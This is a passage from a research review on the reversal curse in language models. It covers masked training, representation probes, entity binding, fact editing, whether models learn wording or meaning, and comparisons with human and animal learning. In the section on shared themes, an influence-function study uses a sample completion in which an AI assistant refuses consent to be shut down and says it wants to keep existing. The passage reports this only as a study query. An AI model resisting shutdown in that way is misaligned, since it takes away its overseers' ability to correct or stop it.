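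### Looking for one shared fact inside the model

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs that trained networks store a fact as a single entry. They compared masked prediction with masked fine-tuning on facts that appeared in the training data only in forward order. Many of the other facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible. The table shows accuracy on reverse queries. Models trained with standard next-token prediction scored near zero.

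| Benchmark | Example of a fact | Masked prediction | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | A > B, as three symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods can't be compared directly on the lower two rows, because masked prediction used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and masked fine-tuning used Gemma-3 4B. The 45.0 percent is well below what Pan and colleagues found with the same method on the same kind of facts, perhaps because they used a different model and scored answers more leniently.

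For the last column, training could hide the relation and the target but never the source. The models still saw both entities together in every sentence, but they could not answer reverse queries. If learning to predict the target from the source had stored one fact that works in both directions, the models should have been able to answer some of them.

The zeros may have another cause. In a further test, the researchers hid the source and the relation but never the target. The model then could not produce the target even in forward order, although the target had been visible at every training step. Apparently, a model doesn't learn to produce a word that it never had to predict. An invented celebrity's name appears nowhere else, so the zero on that benchmark could mean that the model couldn't produce the name at all, whatever it knew about the description. A fairer test would train the model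 to produce the name in unrelated sentences, much as Grosse and colleagues scored the bare name. With the identity bridge, which comes close to this, reverse recall reached about half.

On Simple Reversal, the researchers also varied which parts training could hide. Masked fine-tuning worked to some degree as long as training sometimes hid the source. Masked prediction worked reliably only when training sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target. So practicing forward recall made some difference to reverse recall, which is a little surprising if the model stores the two separately, though it may only have given the model general practice at the task.

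Given "glon are more dangerous than", the models never produced "femp", which would have reversed the meaning of the training sentence, so they had learned more than that the two words belong together.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded the activity inside the MLP layers at the point where a model produces its answer. They compared the states for "A > ?" and "B < ?" using cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. On average over 20 facts, the states for the two directions of a fact were far apart. With masked prediction, they were about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

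The two states must differ somewhat, because one has to lead to B and the other to A. They could be very different even if both queries use the same stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that the states for two directions of one fact, though not identical, should at least be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts.

Two states can be far apart and still have a regular relationship. In some models of word meaning, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". To test whether reversing a fact involves a similar step, the researchers subtracted the state for each reverse query from the state for its forward query, and also subtracted the states of other facts. They then trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

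With masked fine-tuning, the classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. With masked prediction, it mainly failed to distinguish a reversal from a step to another fact about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that models trained with either method store the two directions as separate entries. They acknowledge that a linear probe can't rule out a systematic nonlinear mapping between the two.

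The test can miss simpler rules as well. Suppose that each state is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, drawn independently from a normal distribution around zero, and that reversing a fact rotates its state by a quarter turn to $(-y, x)$. The difference between a fact and its reverse is then $(x + y,\; y - x)$. These differences have exactly the same distribution as the differences between unrelated facts, so no classifier given only the differences could beat 50 percent, even though a single linear rule reverses every fact. A stronger test would be to predict each reverse state from its forward state and check the predictions on new facts.

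The distances suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by entity more strongly than masked prediction does, but the probe suggests the opposite. The ablation is therefore better evidence than either measurement that the fact is stored as two entries.

Kitouni and colleagues saw a hint of more regular structure when they plotted their models' representations of entities in two dimensions. The masked model trained with varying masking rates showed a consistent shift between training and test examples, which the left-to-right model lacked. But the plot doesn't show how the model stores facts about those entities.

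### One entity in two roles

The difficulty may start with how models represent entities, before they learn any facts about them. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point to the same split between lower and upper layers that Grosse and colleagues proposed as a cause. Suppose a model forms one representation of Tom Smith when it reads his name and another when it produces his name. If nothing connects the two, what the model learns about him as a subject won't help when he is the answer. Cognitive scientists use "binding problem" for the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information about one thing.

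To test the idea, Wang and Sun first gave each entity its own vector instead of a name. They trained standard left-to-right transformers on both directions of every fact about one set of entities, but only one direction of each fact about another set. The models then ranked the right answers to the missing reverse queries near the top. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When every entity instead had a two-token name, like a first and last name, reverse accuracy was 0.0 percent.

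Names can't fully explain this difference, because left-to-right models fail on Simple Reversal, which also uses one symbol per entity. Wang and Sun used more entities, trained for three million steps, and reported the checkpoint that did best on the test questions. Any of these could contribute to the difference.

They then built a model meant to give an entity the same representation in both roles. Its lower part, the recognition module, turns a name into a vector. The upper part predicts the answer's vector instead of the tokens of its name, and training compares this prediction with the vector that the recognition module makes from the answer's name. This design is a form of JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). The model could answer many of the reverse queries, but it did worse as it got deeper and as more entities shared a first or last name.

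Wang and Sun trace this decline to interference between entities. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of two entities in the same training step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the activations that produce them, then one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the change that $a$ needs. The second comes from what the model is learning about $b$, and it grows with the overlap between the activations for $a$ and $b$. Learning about one person called Smith would therefore interfere with what the model has stored about another. Replacing part of the recognition module with a memory layer, which gives each name almost its own slot, improved reverse recall considerably. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer, so the mismatch between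 the two roles seems to be the larger obstacle.

Of the models in this section, Wang and Sun's comes closest to storing one fact. It was never trained to predict the tested sources from their targets, as a model trained with masked prediction is. Wang and Sun object to masking and reversed text because, they argue, these methods train the two directions without integrating them. However, their evidence for integration is that the model answers the reverse queries, which it could also do by storing a second, reversed fact whenever it learns the first.

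They acknowledge that someone has to specify where the entities are, and that the memory layer assumes each name belongs to a different entity. This assumption is a serious restriction because it would hinder learning when two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Valentina Tereshkova" and "the first woman to travel to space" do.

### Does an update in one direction reach the other?

A more direct way to tell whether a model has stored one fact or two is to change the fact in one direction and see whether it also changes in the other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes such a test on LLaDA and the 7-billion-parameter diffusion model Dream.

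The researchers first located where LLaDA looks up a fact. They hid both the subject and the object of a statement, then restored internal states from a run in which the subject was visible. Restoring the first attention layer and the next eight MLP layers at the subject's position recovered 94 percent of the effect of seeing the subject. The attention layer brings the wording of the relation into the position of the visible entity, and the MLP layers use the combination to look up the answer. The same process runs when the object is visible and the subject is hidden. A diffusion model therefore has a mechanism for reverse recall, but the lookup starts from a different key.

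They then edited facts and measured how often the model preferred the new answer on reverse questions.

| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, fitted to many masked versions of the statement | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edits worked on the original statements about 95 percent of the time but did not change the reverse answers. In LLaDA, a reverse question activated a forward edit at 0.08 of its full strength, compared with about 0.6 for a reworded forward question.

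This editor writes to a key that the researchers choose, which may explain why its effects are one-way, as they are with similar edits to left-to-right models. But a form of fine-tuning that doesn't choose a key also failed to raise the reverse scores, which fell slightly in both models. A model's ability to recall facts both ways therefore doesn't guarantee that a correction made in one direction will also work in the other. Anyone who corrects a fact in one of these models should edit and test both directions.

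## Does dependence on order mean that models learn surface form and not meaning?

Language models that learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space often can't answer when asked who the first woman in space was, though people who learn this usually can. There are at least three ways to explain this order effect, and only one of them implies that models store sentences and not facts.

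On the surface-form view, training ties what a model learns to the words of a statement and their order. On the recall view, the model learns the fact in a form that doesn't depend on order, but doesn't recall it when asked the reverse question. On the one-way view, the model learns to link many ways of mentioning A to B, which is more general than the original sentence, but it learns no link from B back to A.

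All three views predict that reverse questions fail, so the reversal curse alone can't decide between them. Their other predictions differ.

| View | A new wording in the same order | Training on other facts in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Should fail | Should not help |
| Recall | Should work | Should help, because it gives practice with reverse questions |
| One-way | Should work | Should not help, unless the model learns a general rule of reversal |

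### New wordings in the same order

Some evidence that models learn surface form comes from Matelsky and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning Phi-3 produced "strong word dependence and weak meaning dependence". Several of their tests did not involve reversal. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", with invented words for the letters, the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A" as "A is bigger than C". Training it on the statements that a klarbu is a pimjon and that all pimjons have a greev barely changed the probability of the statement that a klarbu has a greev, or of its denial. The results also varied a great deal with the choice of invented words.

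These failures are weaker evidence than they seem that models learn surface form and not meaning. The training was very light, and the tests required the model to combine two facts, which it could fail to do even if it had learned each fact in a general form.

A more direct test is to reword a single fact while keeping its order. When Grosse and colleagues did this to the sentences about Astrobia, the sentences kept their influence. In training experiments, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 with phrasings that were not in its training data, such as "Hailed as" followed by a description, and it still answered nearly all forward questions about description-first facts. The paraphrases in its training data probably helped it generalize beyond any one wording.

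### From shared words to shared themes

The influence estimates also suggest that larger models learn from texts that share few words with the query. In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that its experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. In the completion, the assistant refuses and says it wants to continue existing and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential documents all shared short strings of words with this query, but their subjects had little or nothing to do with it. One described Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. Another argued that an Israeli government had no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top documents shared few words with the query but had related themes. In the most influential one, a computer named Hal pleads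 with the crew of a spaceship to stay. In the next, a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

Other queries showed the same change with model size. For a word problem about selling clips, Grosse and colleagues show an influential document for the smallest model that concerns a legal dispute over the clips that secured an elevator. For the largest model, they show a calculation of how many friends people have on average. Another query was a search algorithm whose variable names they had replaced with single letters. The smallest model's influential example repeated those letters, while the largest model's was the same algorithm in another programming language.

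These examples are illustrations more than measurements, because the researchers chose which documents to display. They usually left out documents whose influence came from only a few tokens, because many of these looked irrelevant. This filter could make the lists look more thematic than they are. But the researchers used it for both small and large models, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the models.

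The results of a test across languages are harder to explain by shared words. The researchers took the ten most influential English documents for the shutdown query and for a simple factual query about water, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. An English document can't make a Korean completion much more likely just by repeating its words, so the larger models must have learned something that the two languages share. Korean and Turkish sentences also usually end with the verb, unlike English ones, so learning of this kind doesn't require the words to be in exactly the same order.

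The order effect persisted despite greater abstraction. The 52-billion-parameter model has the most thematic influences, but swapping the order of English and Mandarin still sharply reduced a document's influence on it.

For simple facts, most of the influence came through the upper layers, where influential documents tended to share words with the query. For translation, it came mainly through the middle layers, where the researchers found the most abstract patterns. When they counted only influence through the middle layers, the top document for a query about the Consumer Price Index discussed other economic indicators without using that phrase. Word order still mattered a lot in translation, which suggests that its effect is not limited to shallow, word-level learning.

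### Facts that no document states

The surface-form view is hardest to reconcile with evidence that models learn facts the training text never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with code names, such as "City 50337". They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers from the code-named place. No document said that City 50337 was Paris. When asked directly, the models could identify the city, its country and a common local food without any reasoning steps, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

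In other tasks, models trained on single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions could write definitions for some of them. These abilities were unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned certain functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them.

Putting the examples in the prompt worked worse than training on them, the opposite of what happens with reversal. The comparison was uneven, since the prompt held at most 200 examples and training could use thousands, and the researchers did not let the models reason about the prompt. Still, it is evidence that a model can learn a general fact from training that it misses when it sees only a sample of the data in its prompt.

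None of this requires a link from B to A. The training examples mention City 50337 and ask for a distance, and the test questions also start from City 50337. A reverse query would ask which numbered city is Paris. The models could also compute inverses, finding the input that gives a certain output, but this doesn't require recalling any training example backward. The question names the function, so a model that has worked out that the function adds 14 can subtract 14.

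### When a colon hides a fact

The view that models learn facts in only one direction can also make learning sound more flexible than it is. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found that a small change in phrasing can prevent a model from retrieving a fact even when the order stays the same.

They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy was trained on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals, given only in statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question with its answer and the short label "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies were trained on 1,000 new facts, all as plain statements. The table shows how often each copy then produced the right capital for a new fact. Every prompt puts the country before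 the capital, as the training statements did.

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The copy that had seen only statements almost always failed when a colon replaced "is". Training it four times as long on the new facts did not help with the fourth prompt, which looks like an item in a list. In a wider test with 16 prompt forms, accuracy depended on how many of the statement's final words came just before the answer, rising from 2 percent with one word to 97 percent with four.

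The model had stored the capitals even though it failed on the list prompt, so this failure isn't strong support for the surface-form view. Jang and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before it answered a statement prompt, then put this state in place of the one produced by the list prompt. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3 percent. It still reached 95.1 percent when the state came from a prompt about a different country, and 94.6 percent when it came from a prompt about a currency. A state from an unrelated prompt can't contain the right capital. The list prompt therefore lacked a general signal about how to answer, which the wording of a prompt normally provides.

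The first stage had taught one copy to produce this signal after more kinds of prompt, and the facts used in that training hardly mattered. Training on currencies instead of capitals gave 90.0 percent on the list prompt, and even training on capitals paired with the wrong countries gave 63.9 percent.

The copy's learning was fairly narrow, however. The list prompt differs from one of the five training forms only by a dash, and accuracy improved much less on the prompts least like those forms. The researchers tested only small models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already answered 60.3 percent of list prompts correctly without the replacement. Models with broader pretraining may already handle more prompt forms.

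### Is reversal the same kind of failure?

If a colon in a prompt can keep a model from giving a fact it has stored, perhaps a reversed question can too. Jang and colleagues found that the stored capitals left little trace in the model's answers. The right capital rarely came first after a list prompt, even when the researchers compared only the 2,000 capitals in their data. So the finding that GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one does not conclusively prove that it had stored no reverse link.

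But GPT-3 could answer reverse questions of that form. In the tests by Berglund and colleagues, it answered the same kinds of prompt almost perfectly for facts whose training text put the description before the name. It must therefore have lacked something specific to the facts that put the name first.

Capitals and reversal differ most clearly in how training on some facts affects access to others. Training a model on one set of capitals made a different set available through new prompts, even when the training facts were false. But training on some facts in both orders usually doesn't help a model reverse others, as Lampinen and colleagues found with small models that had seen nearly all of their facts in both orders.

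The repair that worked for capitals would also have to do more in a reverse query. When a prompt names a country, the model needs only the signal to produce its capital. A general signal to produce a name isn't enough when the prompt gives a description, because the model still needs a link from that description to one person. If a state taken from unrelated reverse questions did restore the right names, that would be strong evidence for the recall view.

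For facts that a model has seen in one order, the one-way view fits these results best, and it agrees with the evidence that models trained to recall in both directions store two entries. But the range of wordings that lead from A to B depends on the forms the model has already seen, as with the capitals. The link from B back to A is also not always missing, since some small transformers learned to reverse relations in the experiment with invented families.

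### Do "A is B" and "B is A" mean the same thing?

The argument that the reversal curse shows models learn surface form assumes that reversing a statement changes its form but not its meaning. Berglund and colleagues justify this by treating "is" as identity, so that "A is B" implies "B is A". They intended each description to fit only one person, so "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" counts as a statement of identity.

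But many sentences with "is", such as "Rex is a dog", express membership of a group. A model that reversed them all would make many mistakes, so not reversing some sentences could even be a sign that it had learned what they mean. Such a model should still reverse unique descriptions, but not statements of group membership. GPT-3 failed to reverse unique descriptions, and Phi-3 did not distinguish valid from invalid reversals of group membership.

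Even a one-way relation should have *some* effect on the reverse query. Bayes' rule relates the two directions:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If learning "A is B" raises $P(B \mid A)$ and leaves $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ about the same, then $P(A \mid B)$ must rise by the same factor. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common names and a description fits ten of their owners. Someone who knows this should give each of those ten names a probability of one in ten after the description, up from one in a thousand without it. Similarly, knowing that Rex is a dog makes "Rex" a better answer to "Name a dog" than a random word, although many other answers are possible. A model needs only this kind of increase to pass the log-probability test, and GPT-3 did not pass.

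The two orders can also differ in emphasis. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" suits a text about Tereshkova, while "The first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova" suits a history of spaceflight. Both sentences are true in the same circumstances, but a good model of text should reflect where writers would use each one. Emphasis affects how likely someone is to start with the description. A reverse query supplies the description and tests only whether the model gives the correct name, which does not depend on emphasis.

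Swapping the English and Mandarin halves of a translation document preserves its content but changes the skill it teaches. Many people can read a foreign language much better than they can write it, yet they still understand what they read. The drop in influence for swapped translations is therefore poor evidence that models learn surface form and not meaning, even though it is good evidence that order matters.

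### People, macaques and pigeons

People also find some things harder to recall backward. Berglund and colleagues give the examples of the alphabet and memorized poems, and cite psychologists who think forward and backward recall use different mechanisms. In a 1995 experiment by Li and Lewandowsky, changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward but not forward recall. But repeating a list in reverse is a different task from reversing a fact, since someone who struggles to recite the alphabet backward still knows the letters.

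The way people learn pairs is a closer comparison. In one experiment in *Cling together, swing together*, 130 people learned to associate the names Max and Ron with the words "neat" and "calm". They gave the right word for a name 58 or 61 percent of the time, and the right name for a word 55 or 57 percent of the time. Only the name-to-word scores were significantly above 50 percent, which the researchers treated as chance, but the gap between the two directions is far smaller than in GPT-3.

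*Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of humans and macaque monkeys. Both species learned pairs, such as a picture followed by a made-up word, always in the same order. During the scans, the researchers sometimes mismatched the pairs, reversed them, or did both. A stronger brain response to a mismatch is a sign of surprise, which means the brain had learned the original pair.

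People's brains responded to mismatches in both orders, with no significant difference between the two orders, while the macaques' brains responded only to mismatches in the trained order. The macaques showed this pattern after about 960 presentations of each pair in one experiment, and again in another where the pictures predicted how much reward they would get. The researchers tested only four macaques, which limits conclusions about the species.

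The comparison is like the log-probability test for GPT-3, since both check whether the right A is less surprising after B than a wrong one. On this measure, language models resemble the macaques. Most other animals in the studies that van Kerkoerle and colleagues review also had trouble with reversed pairs. Baboons that had learned pairs to above 80 percent accuracy fell to 54 percent when the order changed, where chance was 50. But they relearned the reversed pairs slightly better than mismatched ones, so they may have kept a weak trace of the link. A chimpanzee named Ai at first needed training in each direction. Exceptions include a well-trained sea lion and a beluga whale.

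Critics have questioned the evidence that people reverse pairs spontaneously. Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 human studies and found that nearly all could have accidentally helped people, either by showing both items at once or by hinting in the instructions that the pairs worked both ways. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) reports two experiments designed to avoid these problems. On some trials, reversing a learned pair would lead people to the wrong answer, so symmetry would lower their scores. In the second experiment, the first picture also disappeared one second before the possible answers appeared. Both experiments found robust evidence of symmetry.

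Research on pigeons offers an explanation for the failure to reverse learned pairs that is close to one proposed for language models. Navarro and Wasserman describe Urcuioli's theory that a pigeon may treat the same picture as two different things, depending on whether it is the cue or the answer. Learning to go from cue X to answer A would then not affect what the pigeon does when A is the cue. In some experiments, pigeons were more likely to reverse pairs if they had also learned to match each picture with itself. Wang and Sun's binding problem is a similar split between an entity in the question and the same entity in the answer, and the identity bridge is a similar remedy. Neither remedy works reliably. Matching a picture with itself did not readily lead pigeons to reverse pairs when they had to choose between two answers, and plain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not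 work in Llama.

Van Kerkoerle and colleagues regard reversibility as a necessary feature of symbols, and propose that the capacity for it may have evolved only in humans. A language model's failure to reverse what it learned in training doesn't show that it lacks this capacity, because the same model can reverse a statement in its prompt almost perfectly. The analogy with animals fails in this important respect, since nothing in the animal experiments corresponds to the difference between information in a model's prompt and information in its weights.

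The analogy with people is imperfect too, because people don't learn facts only by predicting the next word. Someone who has just heard about Tereshkova can think about the fact and rephrase it, much as a model can write out inferences and then train on them. But infants of four or five months also seem to reverse pairs, so deliberate rephrasing can't be the whole explanation. van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that the brain may replay sequences of events both forward and backward. Such replay occurs in other animals, and the researchers leave testing whether it has spread to more of the human brain for future work. If replay is the mechanism, human learning partly resembles training on reversed text, and people may recall facts in both directions because they learn each direction separately.
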